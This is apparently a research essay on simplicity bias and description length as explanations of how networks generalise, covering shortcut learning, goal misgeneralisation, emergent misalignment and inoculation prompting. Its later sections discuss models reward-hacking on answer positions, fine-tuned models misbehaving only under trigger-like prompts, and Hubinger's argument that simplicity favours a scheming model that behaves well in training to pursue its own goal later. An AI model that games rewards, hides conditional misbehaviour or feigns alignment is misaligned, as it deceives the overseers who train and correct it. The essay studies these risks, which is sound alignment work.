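In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Tom Marty and colleagues treat a network as if it minimised the two-part description length of its training data. With N examples, it would choose the rule with the lowest total of

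model cost + N × excess data cost.

The model cost is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule. The excess data cost is how many more bits per label the rule needs, on average, than the true probabilities would. The model cost is counted once, while the excess data cost is added for every example.

Suppose the shortcut has a model cost of L₁ and an excess data cost of d₁, and the intended rule has costs of L₂ and d₂. The totals are equal when L₁ + Nd₁ = L₂ + Nd₂. Solving for N gives the switching point:

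N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂)

If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, N* is 2,000 / 0.05, or 40,000 examples. With 10,000 examples the intended rule saves only 500 bits, so the shortcut still gives the shorter total description. With 100,000 it saves 5,000 bits, more than the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe it.

### Digits with colours and watermarks

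Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network has to classify each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9), and it can use the digit's shape, its colour or a watermark in the last column of pixels. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed.

In scenario A, three quarters of the images come from the same environment and there are no watermarks. Colour therefore gives the right answer 75% of the time, while shape always does. Colour is easier to learn, but because it is sometimes wrong, a network that uses it still needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more.

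In scenario B, shape is the simpler rule but not the most accurate one. The two environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The researchers also flip 15% of the labels, so shape is right only 85% of the time. But the colours match the labels after flipping, and each environment has its own set of 50 watermarks. A network that memorises all 100 can work out the environment from the watermark and then the label from the colour, without mistakes. This rule fails in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark rule when they had more data.

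To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's model cost by prequential coding, using networks trained on data in which only the relevant clue predicted the label. Across all the set-ups, the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the amounts of data at which ordinary networks changed rules. As the theory predicts, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable clue, and kept using shape for longer when there were more watermarks to memorise.

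Prequential coding measures simplicity relative to the learner. The prediction still isn't trivial, because the researchers measured the code lengths on separate data and then used them to predict what a network would do when several clues were available.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar trend on another version of the coloured digits. With 500 training examples, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 69% accuracy on test images where colour had become misleading, while one trained only on grey images reached 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%.

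### A window for the intended rule

Both scenarios can apply to the same task. Suppose that, besides the shortcut and the intended rule, there is a complicated rule that exploits the training environment and fits perfectly. The table uses invented numbers to show the total number of bits each rule requires.

| Rule | Model cost | Excess cost per example | Total, 10,000 examples | Total, 100,000 | Total, 2,000,000 |
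|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.06 | **700** | 6,100 | 120,100 |
| Intended rule | 2,100 | 0.01 | 2,200 | **3,100** | 22,100 |
| Environment rule | 12,100 | 0 | 12,100 | 12,100 | **12,100** |

The intended rule wins between 40,000 and 1,000,000 examples. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep a network on the intended rule, because the environment rule's better fit doesn't yet make up for its extra complexity. Such a range doesn't always exist, though. If the environment rule took only 2,500 bits to specify, it would overtake both of the others at 40,000 examples, and the intended rule would not be the clear winner at any amount of data.

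The theory assumes that each rule uses its own separate clues, so it predicts an abrupt switch between rules, but the networks changed gradually and mixed the clues near the switching point. Most real tasks have many clues that each help a little. The experiments also used small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on tiny images, because estimating how hard a rule is to learn means training many networks from scratch. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complicated rules easier to learn afterwards. This would help the intended rule, but it could help a complicated rival just as much.

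### When both rules fit equally well

In Scenario A, the intended rule is eventually preferred only because the colour rule makes mistakes in training. If the intended rule and its rival fit the training distribution equally well, then d₁ = d₂ and the denominator of N* is zero. Each new example adds the same amount to both totals, so the rule with the lower model cost is still preferred however much data of the same kind is added.

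This is the most important case for alignment. A model that is honest everywhere and a model that is honest only where people can check will do equally well on every example people can check. The theory then gives no reason to expect the model that is honest everywhere unless claim (b) holds, meaning the intended generalisation is simpler than its rivals by the network's own measure.

A few hundred examples on which the rules disagree can change this. Suppose both rules allow for one wrong label in a hundred. Each time the shortcut is wrong and the intended rule is right, encoding the label takes about 6.6 more bits under the shortcut. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, about 300 such examples make up the difference. The network needs about 30,000 training examples to see that many if one in a hundred is of this kind, and about 300 million if one in a million is.

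Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks chose colour over shape, ran the same test with photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks generally relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these cues together didn't fully explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled. Designers may not know what the rival rule is, which makes it hard to collect examples that the rule gets wrong.

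An earlier study, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), found an even more extreme preference. It measured a feature's simplicity by how many cuts it takes to separate two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one cut, with one class above it and the other below. A "5-slab" feature arranges the classes in five alternating bands, so it needs four. The researchers trained a network on data with one simple feature and 249 complicated ones, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the network's ability to separate the classes to chance, while scrambling all 249 complicated ones made no difference.

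They found the same thing with images. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a 1 above a truck. Several large networks used only the digits, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to learn from the photographs alone.

The networks relied on a simple feature even when it was less accurate than more complex ones. Shah and colleagues gave them a linear feature that could predict 95% of the labels and several 7-slab features that could each predict all of them. The networks used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. The training set was large enough for them to learn the 7-slab features perfectly when the linear one was missing.

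The formula for N* may explain this. The linear feature leaves about a tenth of the labels to guesswork, so encoding the labels takes about 0.1 extra bits per example. If a network needs 5,000 examples to learn the slabs, and each label takes about one bit to encode while the network is still guessing, then encoding the slabs takes about 5,000 bits. The switching point, N*, is then about 50,000 examples. A dataset can therefore be large enough for a network to learn the slabs on their own, but far too small to make them a better choice than the linear feature.

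*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also finds that a network may rely on a feature that is easy to extract over one that better predicts the label. Its theory shows that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has this bias, but a linear network does not.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent chooses actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

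Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The reward was correct in every training level, but an agent trying to get the coin and an agent trying to go right would have earned the same amount.

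The agent did sometimes pick up the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may be because the standard agent was better at staying alive, not because it went out of its way for the coin.

"Go right" sounds simpler than "get the coin", but Langosco and colleagues didn't measure either goal's description length, so CoinRun is weaker evidence about simplicity than the coloured digits. It is also hard to say what the agent had learned, because training produced two different mistakes in the same system. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall.

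A rival goal can also have advantages besides simplicity. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. They suggest this happened partly because collecting keys gives more frequent signs of progress than opening chests.

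When two rules are about equally easy to learn, a tiny difference at the start of training may decide which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found that this preference was less meaningful than it looked. An image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in its random seed. The channel that an agent happened to use explained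 about half of the variation in a related test.

An agent's earlier training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find one coloured shape, or one and then another, and tested them on pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent: a single score for each object predicted which one they chose more often in about 90% of new pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Scimeca and colleagues found.

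Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. For example, if both targets had the same colour, the agent learned to value the second target's shape much less than it would have otherwise. So reversing the two stages could change what the agent ended up pursuing. This suggests that how hard a goal is to learn depends on what the agent has already learned, so we can't judge it from a description of the goal alone.

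### What kind of variety helps?

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agents far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to get coins anywhere in the level even when the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth.

But 2% isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner wherever the cheese was, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. When the cheese was usually on a dish, having it off the dish in about 1% of the mazes was enough. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses very little reward on average if the cheese is nearly always there,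 so training does little to change this behaviour.

Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish maze. The formula for N* suggests it should have helped more, since a longer run includes more mazes that distinguish the two goals. One possible reason is that Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each amount of data, whereas the mouse had to unlearn its earlier behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with training that concentrates on mazes where the agent has high regret, meaning its reward is far below the best possible. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese isn't in the corner, so training gives it more of those mazes. In the corner maze, this method worked when 1% of mazes distinguished the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked even when only one in 100,000 did. However, the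 method works only if training encounters or creates some of these mazes and rewards the agent correctly in them.

More varied data can make a shortcut worse if the variation is tied to the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they asked for the second task from the first camera position, the robot often did the first task instead, and it succeeded in only 20% of tests. Success rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Camera position then no longer determined the task, though neither original task had been filmed from the other position. In a simulation where tasks didn't share camera positions, increasing the number of positions from two to ten reduced success to zero, because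 the robot had more ways to identify the task without following the instruction.

Variety can also help when the rules agree on every training example. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on simple rules, with data in which each word always had the same role. A model could learn the rule or memorise each word's role. When the researchers reversed the roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those trained with a larger vocabulary still followed the rule.

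Description length offers a plausible explanation. If each word has one of two possible roles, memorising the roles takes about 100 bits for 100 words and 10,000 bits for 10,000 words, while the rule stays the same length. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly in each case. Designers may therefore be able to influence which of two equally well-fitting solutions a network learns, provided they know what the rival to the intended rule is and can make it longer to describe.

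Varied data may work less well once a model has learned the shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths problems where the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. In about 29% of the test problems, it reached the right number in its written reasoning but chose the wrong option.

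The two rules earned equal reward only if the model never made a mistake in maths. A model that gets a third of the problems wrong earns more reward by always choosing A. This may be why the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. Some recovered almost completely on the maths problems. But in two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of the questions in a small test on other subjects, such as biology and management.

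## Why does fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task change it broadly?

Emergent misalignment happens when fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. It is the closest thing we have to a test of simplicity bias in language models. A narrow rule, such as "write insecure code", and a general rule, such as "behave badly", both fit the fine-tuning data but imply different behaviour almost everywhere else.

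Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck, and some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

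Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same kind of code, but the requests said it was for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data is still misaligned when the test questions resemble the training prompts. In Nadaf's replication on a smaller model, the models trained on the educational data also gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the insecure code data (1.8% to 5.2%).

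Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) investigated why training a model on bad medical advice changes more than its medical advice. To compare this general solution with a narrow one, in which only the medical advice changes, they had to produce the narrow one by adding a KL penalty to the loss.

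KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model chooses reply A 90% of the time and reply B 10% of the time, and fine-tuning reverses these figures, the divergence is about 1.76 nats. Training then minimises

loss on the bad advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On questions outside medicine, a broadly misaligned model pays the penalty for every answer it has changed, while a narrowly misaligned one pays almost nothing. A strong enough penalty on such questions therefore makes the narrow solution the better one.

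The comparison measures the efficiency and stability of the update that fine-tuning adds to the original weights. Efficiency is how low the loss on the training task gets for an update of a given norm. Stability is how little that loss rises when random noise disturbs the update.

An update is more efficient if it reaches a lower loss with the same norm. As a toy example, suppose the original model is equally likely to give good or bad medical advice, and that each unit of an update's norm adds 2 to the log-odds of bad advice along the general direction but only 1 along the narrow direction. With a norm of 2, the general update raises the probability of bad advice to 98%, for a loss of 0.018 nats, while the narrow update raises it to 88%, for a loss of 0.127 nats. The narrow update needs twice the norm to reach the same loss as the general one.

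*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution needs a smaller update and is more stable than the narrow one. When training continued from the narrow solution without the penalty, the misalignment soon spread again. This suggests that models don't learn the general solution only because training happens to reach it first.

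Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty, but they calculated it on the bad advice, so it also discouraged the narrow behaviour. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 19.75% to 1.58% on general questions and from 51.73% to 35.77% on medical questions.

They had more success with data. They looked for ordinary, harmless examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does, excluding refusals. Mixing in 5% of these, about 270 examples, reduced general misalignment to 1.48% and left medical misalignment at 52.35%. So the network can learn a fairly narrow solution without a penalty if the general one fits a few hundred training examples poorly. The formula for the switching point between two rules suggests roughly the same result.

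### Is the general solution simpler?

Efficiency resembles the weight norm, and stability resembles what the local learning coefficient measures, which is how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. Soligo and colleagues' general solution is simpler by both standards, but a solution could do well on both for reasons other than simplicity.

The narrow solution needs a gate, some part of the network that checks whether a question is medical before the model gives bad advice. Suppose the gate mistakenly misses 2% of medical questions, and that on those the model gives the bad answer a probability of 1% instead of 90%. The loss is then about 4.5 nats higher on each missed question, which raises the average loss by 0.09 nats. The general solution has no gate, so it avoids this extra loss. Noise could also shift the gate's threshold, which would make the narrow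 solution less stable.

On this account, training favours the general solution partly because it fits the data better, not only because it is simpler. As with the coloured digits, a better fit matters more as the data grow, though training may also improve the gate. Efficiency and stability both depend on the training loss, so neither measure alone can separate the effect of better fit from that of simplicity.

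Nadaf's measurements also complicate the idea that the general solution occupies more of weight space. Nadaf had the openly available model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity was similar across four unrelated domains. If the general solution had more room in the strongest sense, the loss should barely rise along the corresponding directions in weight space, perhaps with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. Nadaf found an exponent of 2.001, the ordinary value, and about seven times the curvature of comparable random directions.

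High curvature means that a small step has a large effect. This fits the claim that the general solution is efficient, but it doesn't support the idea that the solution is unusually flat. It also doesn't refute the stability result, because Nadaf measured curvature around the original model and used a different loss.

Nadaf also removed this shared pattern from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. However, removing the shared pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the general and narrow solutions seem to rely on many of the same internal mechanisms.

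In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules to look for a better-aligned solution. None produced a model with meaningfully better broad alignment at the same or lower training loss. This suggests that the preference for the general solution doesn't depend on a particular schedule, although all the runs may have ended up in the same region of parameter space.

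### How general is it?

The general solution may produce less misalignment on prompts unlike the fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. They grouped prompts at similar distances and compared the groups' average scores for evil answers after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, so misalignment tended to be weaker further from the fine-tuning data. The correlation for individual prompts is probably weaker, since averaging within groups removes much of the variation.

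The format of the data mattered too. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misaligned answers to the standard questions fell by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads easily between subjects but much less between types of task. A model that learns to give bad medical advice may therefore also give bad financial advice but not write bad code.

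Models also differ widely in how much narrow fine-tuning affects their broader behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training domain. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The Qwen score may be so low because of the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

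The usual test questions can miss some of the change. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also note that reported rates depend on the judge and the thresholds. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on this and similar kinds of misalignment needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it for safety decisions.

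These results make it doubtful that models learn "behave badly everywhere". They seem to learn something between the narrow rule and the general one, which applies more strongly to prompts that resemble the training data. This behaviour still extends well beyond the narrow task and needs explaining, but comparing only the narrow and general rules leaves out most of the possibilities.

### Using what the model already has

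For a network trained from scratch, the general rule should be more complicated than the narrow one, because the network would have to learn what counts as harm in finance, programming and everything else, as well as in medicine. A pretrained model has already learned these things from text. For fine-tuning, the relevant measure of simplicity is therefore the length of the description needed to specify the change, given everything the model already contains.

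Pretraining can make a general rule shorter to describe than a narrow one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 5,000 bits to describe harmful medical advice from scratch and 100,000 bits to describe harm in general. Suppose also that a pretrained model already represents 1,000 traits, including harmfulness, and 1,000 topics, including medicine. Selecting a trait then takes about 10 bits, while selecting a trait and a topic takes about 20, plus whatever it takes to connect them. The general rule, which was 95,000 bits longer before pretraining, is now at least about 10 bits shorter.

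The fine-tuning method can itself favour solutions that are simple relative to the pretrained model. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Shrinking the additional weights to zero restores the original model, so weight decay penalises distance from the pretrained model rather than the size of all the weights.

Narrow fine-tuning may change a model broadly because the trait it trains belongs to a character with other, related traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Bad medical advice in the fine-tuning data would then be evidence about which character is speaking. If that character is malicious, the model only has to switch to it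 to become malicious on other subjects too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In four models, fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single features directly in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

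Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased broad misalignment. We would expect this if training favours rules with shorter descriptions, because four narrow rules take longer to describe than one, while the description of the general rule stays the same length.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation. The fine-tuned models' behaviour depended on distance from their training data, but the behaviour of a model given an evil character through its prompt did not. The researchers also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment was similar for medical and financial advice but almost unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. These findings are a good objection to the idea that fine-tuning always switches the whole model to one evil character. They are a weaker objection to the idea that existing concepts are easy to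 use, since a model can have several concepts of bad behaviour and different data can activate different ones.

A model might also contain several policies, each used in certain contexts. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses deliberately artificial models to show that training can change which policy a model follows without changing the policies themselves.

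### Changing what is cheap

If the simplicity of a solution depends on what the model has already learned, developers could make good behaviour simpler by changing the earlier training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. Synthetic documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text and covered the first set of scenarios but not the second.

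| Text about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents to the pretraining data worked much better than removing misaligned ones, and the advantage remained after later training in conversation and safety. When the models were then prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra aligned documents. Adding these documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit.

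After the later training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary model. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which more text about a behaviour makes it easier for a model to adopt. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model's greater knowledge of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. The scenarios were multiple-choice questions, so they tested a model's predictions of what an AI assistant would do more directly than its own behaviour over a long task.

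The cheese experiment showed that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can determine which values it learns from the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in AI agents by first training them on documents about the developers' specification for the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour in situations very different from the training data. Training on situations close to the test did not generalise in this way.

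Narrow training can also improve a model's behaviour broadly. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues started with a small model that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned each copy on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safe responses to requests about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. Even the copy that improved least gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often across a broad range of harmful requests.

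General caution about harmful requests could explain that result, but the models also picked up some of the differences between the ethical systems that Del Pinal and colleagues had used to write the safe responses. For example, a model trained on consequentialist responses about a single kind of request agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with the view that moral rules hold whatever the consequences. So the preference for general solutions doesn't favour bad ones in particular, and it can help designers if the data suggest a general solution they want.

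### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes how strongly a simplicity prior favours a solution, without changing the responses in the training data. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove it when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally learns both habits. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts and then removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

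They used the same method against emergent misalignment, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the broad misalignment that came from fine-tuning on insecure code, cheating on tests or unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training data less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. Suppose the original model gives a bad answer a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. If the instruction raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.7 nats before any training. The model can already follow instructions, and doing so provides most of the reduction in loss that would otherwise come from a new general disposition. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*,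 found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait in the original model, the better it prevents the model from learning that trait.

The method depends on the wording of the instruction. An instruction that described the flaws in the code worked, but a very similar one that left them out did not. The method is also less effective in some models. In Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, it only reduced broad misalignment after fine-tuning on medical advice from 19.75% to 9.75%.

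### When a condition becomes worth learning

A model inoculated with an instruction during training can learn to misbehave when it later sees a similar one. Dubiński and colleagues found that both the original instruction and harmless instructions with a similar form brought the misalignment back, even when some of the harmless ones had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own responses or including written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

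Mixing in good data can also teach a model to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. With up to 90% insecure code, under 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, as in the code examples, the rate was 22.3% even with 20% insecure code. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt resembled the code data. The models seem to have learned this gate because misbehaving everywhere would have fit the good data poorly.

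Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can even strengthen a behaviour that the bad data alone barely teach. In a harmless example, they trained a small model to answer with obsolete nineteenth-century bird names when the user was called Michael. After training on 600 of these examples alone, the model answered general questions from Michael in a nineteenth-century style about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names raised this to 72%, while the rate for other users remained low.

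They explain this with a regression model much like the calculation with colour and shape. Suppose the bird task has strength 3, as colour did, and the name Michael has strength 1, as shape did. While the two always occur together, the name again gets a weight of 0.1, so the answer to a general question from Michael, which contains the name but not the task, has a tenth of the old-fashioned style. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the style, which forces the task's weight to zero. The name's weight then has to rise to 1, and Michael gets the full style on every subject. The squared norm rises from 0.10 to 1, but no solution with a smaller norm fits all the data.

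In a test with examples of cheating, the clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the inoculation instruction was present, but left it almost unchanged under an ordinary instruction. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the bad ones in task and format. When the clean data consisted of maths problems, the rate was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. Testing the bad examples separately would have revealed very little wrong with them.

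## Does simplicity favour a scheming model over an aligned one?

Dubiński and colleagues could expose hidden misbehaviour because they knew which prompts would bring it out. A capable schemer would be much harder to catch. It behaves well in training as a means to a goal of its own, so it can match an aligned model on every training example. Since the two models would then have the same loss, inductive bias has to determine which one training produces. Hubinger argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a bias towards simplicity favours the schemer.

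### Three models that behave alike

Hubinger assumes that the training tasks are so varied and difficult that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. A shortcut such as running to the right in CoinRun would fail on some of them. Three kinds of model could still succeed, and Hubinger explains them with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Suppose God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ does so because he already shares God's values. Martin Luther does so because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and he studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal cares about other things, but he follows the Bible carefully because he doesn't want to go to hell.

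The corresponding models are:

- An internally aligned model (Christ), which contains the designers' goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model (Luther), which contains a pointer to that goal. It aims to find out what the designers want and then do it.
- A deceptively aligned model (Pascal), which is a schemer. It has some other long-term goal, and it behaves well so that it will survive training and can pursue that goal later.

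Hubinger treats the complexity of each model as a sum:

world model + optimiser + goal.

The world model represents how things work, and the optimiser finds actions that achieve the goal. All three models need roughly the same world model and optimiser, so only their goals differ in complexity. The internally aligned model needs a full description of what the designers want, and the corrigibly aligned model needs a description that reliably identifies it. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. A model that maximises paperclips has the same reason to behave well during training as one that maximises stamps, so training can produce whichever long-term goal is simplest.

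Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full description takes 10,000 bits, the pointer takes 200 and the schemer's goal takes 50. If the designers choose an objective twice as complicated, the full description grows to 20,000 bits and the pointer may grow too, but the schemer's goal still takes 50. Hubinger concludes that the schemer must be the simplest of the three once the designers' objective is complicated enough.

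Hubinger thinks the pointer is hard to get right, though it may seem simple. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but this pointer fails if the duckling sees a human first. "Do what this person says" and "do what the head of the company says" might lead to the same behaviour on most training tasks but different behaviour on a few.

One listener objected that the schemer must be more complicated, because it needs its own goal as well as an understanding of the designers' goal. Hubinger replied that all three models have that understanding in their world models. The schemer works out how to behave each time it runs, which takes extra computation but no extra description in the weights.

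A scheming model's simplicity advantage disappears if the designers want the model to have a simple goal. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and co-authors have elsewhere called "minimise next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. A developer might also train a model just to collect gold coins.

### Counting schemers

In his talk, Hubinger also makes a rougher argument by counting the models of each kind. There is only one Christ, because only one set of values is exactly God's. There are several Luthers, because there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible, and vast numbers of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

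Carlsmith warns against confusing this counting argument with the simplicity argument. A class can be large even if every model in it is complicated, and a class that is called simple only because it is probable is simple in a trivial sense. The two arguments are connected under a prior that gives each goal a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its description length in bits, because having more goals can make up for longer descriptions. For example, 1,024 goals of 60 bits each have the same combined weight as one 50-bit goal.

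In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. For a network that adds pairs of four-digit numbers, there are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers. The training set in the experiment they discuss contained only 992 questions. Among the functions that answer all 992 correctly, the share that also get more than half of the test questions right is too small for standard software to calculate. Judging by these counts, the network should fail on new questions, but trained networks do generalise.

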